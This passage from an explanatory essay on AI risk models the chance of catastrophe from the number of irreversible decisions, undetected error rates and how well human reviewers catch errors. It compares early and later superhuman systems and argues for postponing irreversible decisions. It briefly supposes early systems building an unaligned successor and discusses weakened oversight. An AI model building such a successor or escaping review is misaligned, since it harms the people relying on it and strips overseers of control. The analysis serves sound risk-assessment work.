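| Higher stakes | 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Pessimistic | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10% | About 10% |

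The pessimistic risk is about 10,000 times the optimistic one. The number of decisions and the chance of catastrophe each contribute a factor of 10, while the chance of an undetected error contributes a factor of 100.

Losing effective review could account for that entire factor of 100, even if the AI system is no worse. Suppose the system makes an error in 1 of every 1,000 decisions in both cases. If reviewers catch 99% of its errors, the chance of an undetected error in any one decision is 1 in 100,000. If they catch none, it's 1 in 1,000. This makes the evidence on tired reviewers and shared blind spots very relevant.

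The rate of undetected errors is the most important input and the hardest to measure. By the rule of three, people would need to see about 300,000 comparable decisions without an undetected error to support a rate of 1 in 100,000. The optimistic case includes only 100 decisions, so they would have to rely on tests of individual steps, safety margins and evidence from less important decisions. The number of irreversible decisions is easier to control, because governments and companies can make fewer of them.

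Uncertainty about which case is right also raises the overall estimate. Someone who gives each case a 50% chance should put the total risk at about 5%, because the optimistic case adds almost nothing. They would have to be about 99% sure of the optimistic case to bring the total down to 0.1%.

The model treats errors as independent. If all 1,000 decisions in the pessimistic case relied on the same theory, a catastrophe would be much less likely, but a wrong theory could cause about 100 catastrophes instead of one.

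### Early and later superhuman systems

These inputs would probably change as AI improved. The first superhuman systems might be only modestly better than the best people, and only at some tasks. For example, they might be excellent at programming and AI research but no better than a good civil servant at predicting the effects of a policy. People could still check much of their work and run essential services without them. But these systems would have short track records, and developers might be competing intensely to build the next generation.

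Much more capable systems should make fewer errors, but people might trust them with more decisions and far larger projects. People might also be unable to check the systems' work without help from other AI systems. Suppose the early systems make 100 irreversible decisions, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of an undetected error, and each such error has a 1% chance of being catastrophic. Later systems make 10,000 such decisions, each with a 1 in 1 million chance of an undetected error, and each error has a 10% chance of being catastrophic. The risk of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 in both periods, because the larger number of decisions and higher stakes cancel a thousandfold improvement in reliability.

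The successor problem is most urgent in the early period, because the first superhuman systems may help build all the later ones. If they build an unaligned successor, its greater competence will make the harm worse. Failures in many places at once become more dangerous as society depends more on AI, so they are probably a larger risk later. Irreversible projects could go wrong in either period, since early systems would be more likely to misjudge them and later systems could attempt much larger ones.

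This is a good reason to postpone irreversible decisions where possible. If people left 90 of the 100 early decisions to the later systems, the early risk would fall from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, while the later risk would rise by less than 1 in 100,000. Postponing would be much harder for a country that expected a rival to act first or faced an emergency.
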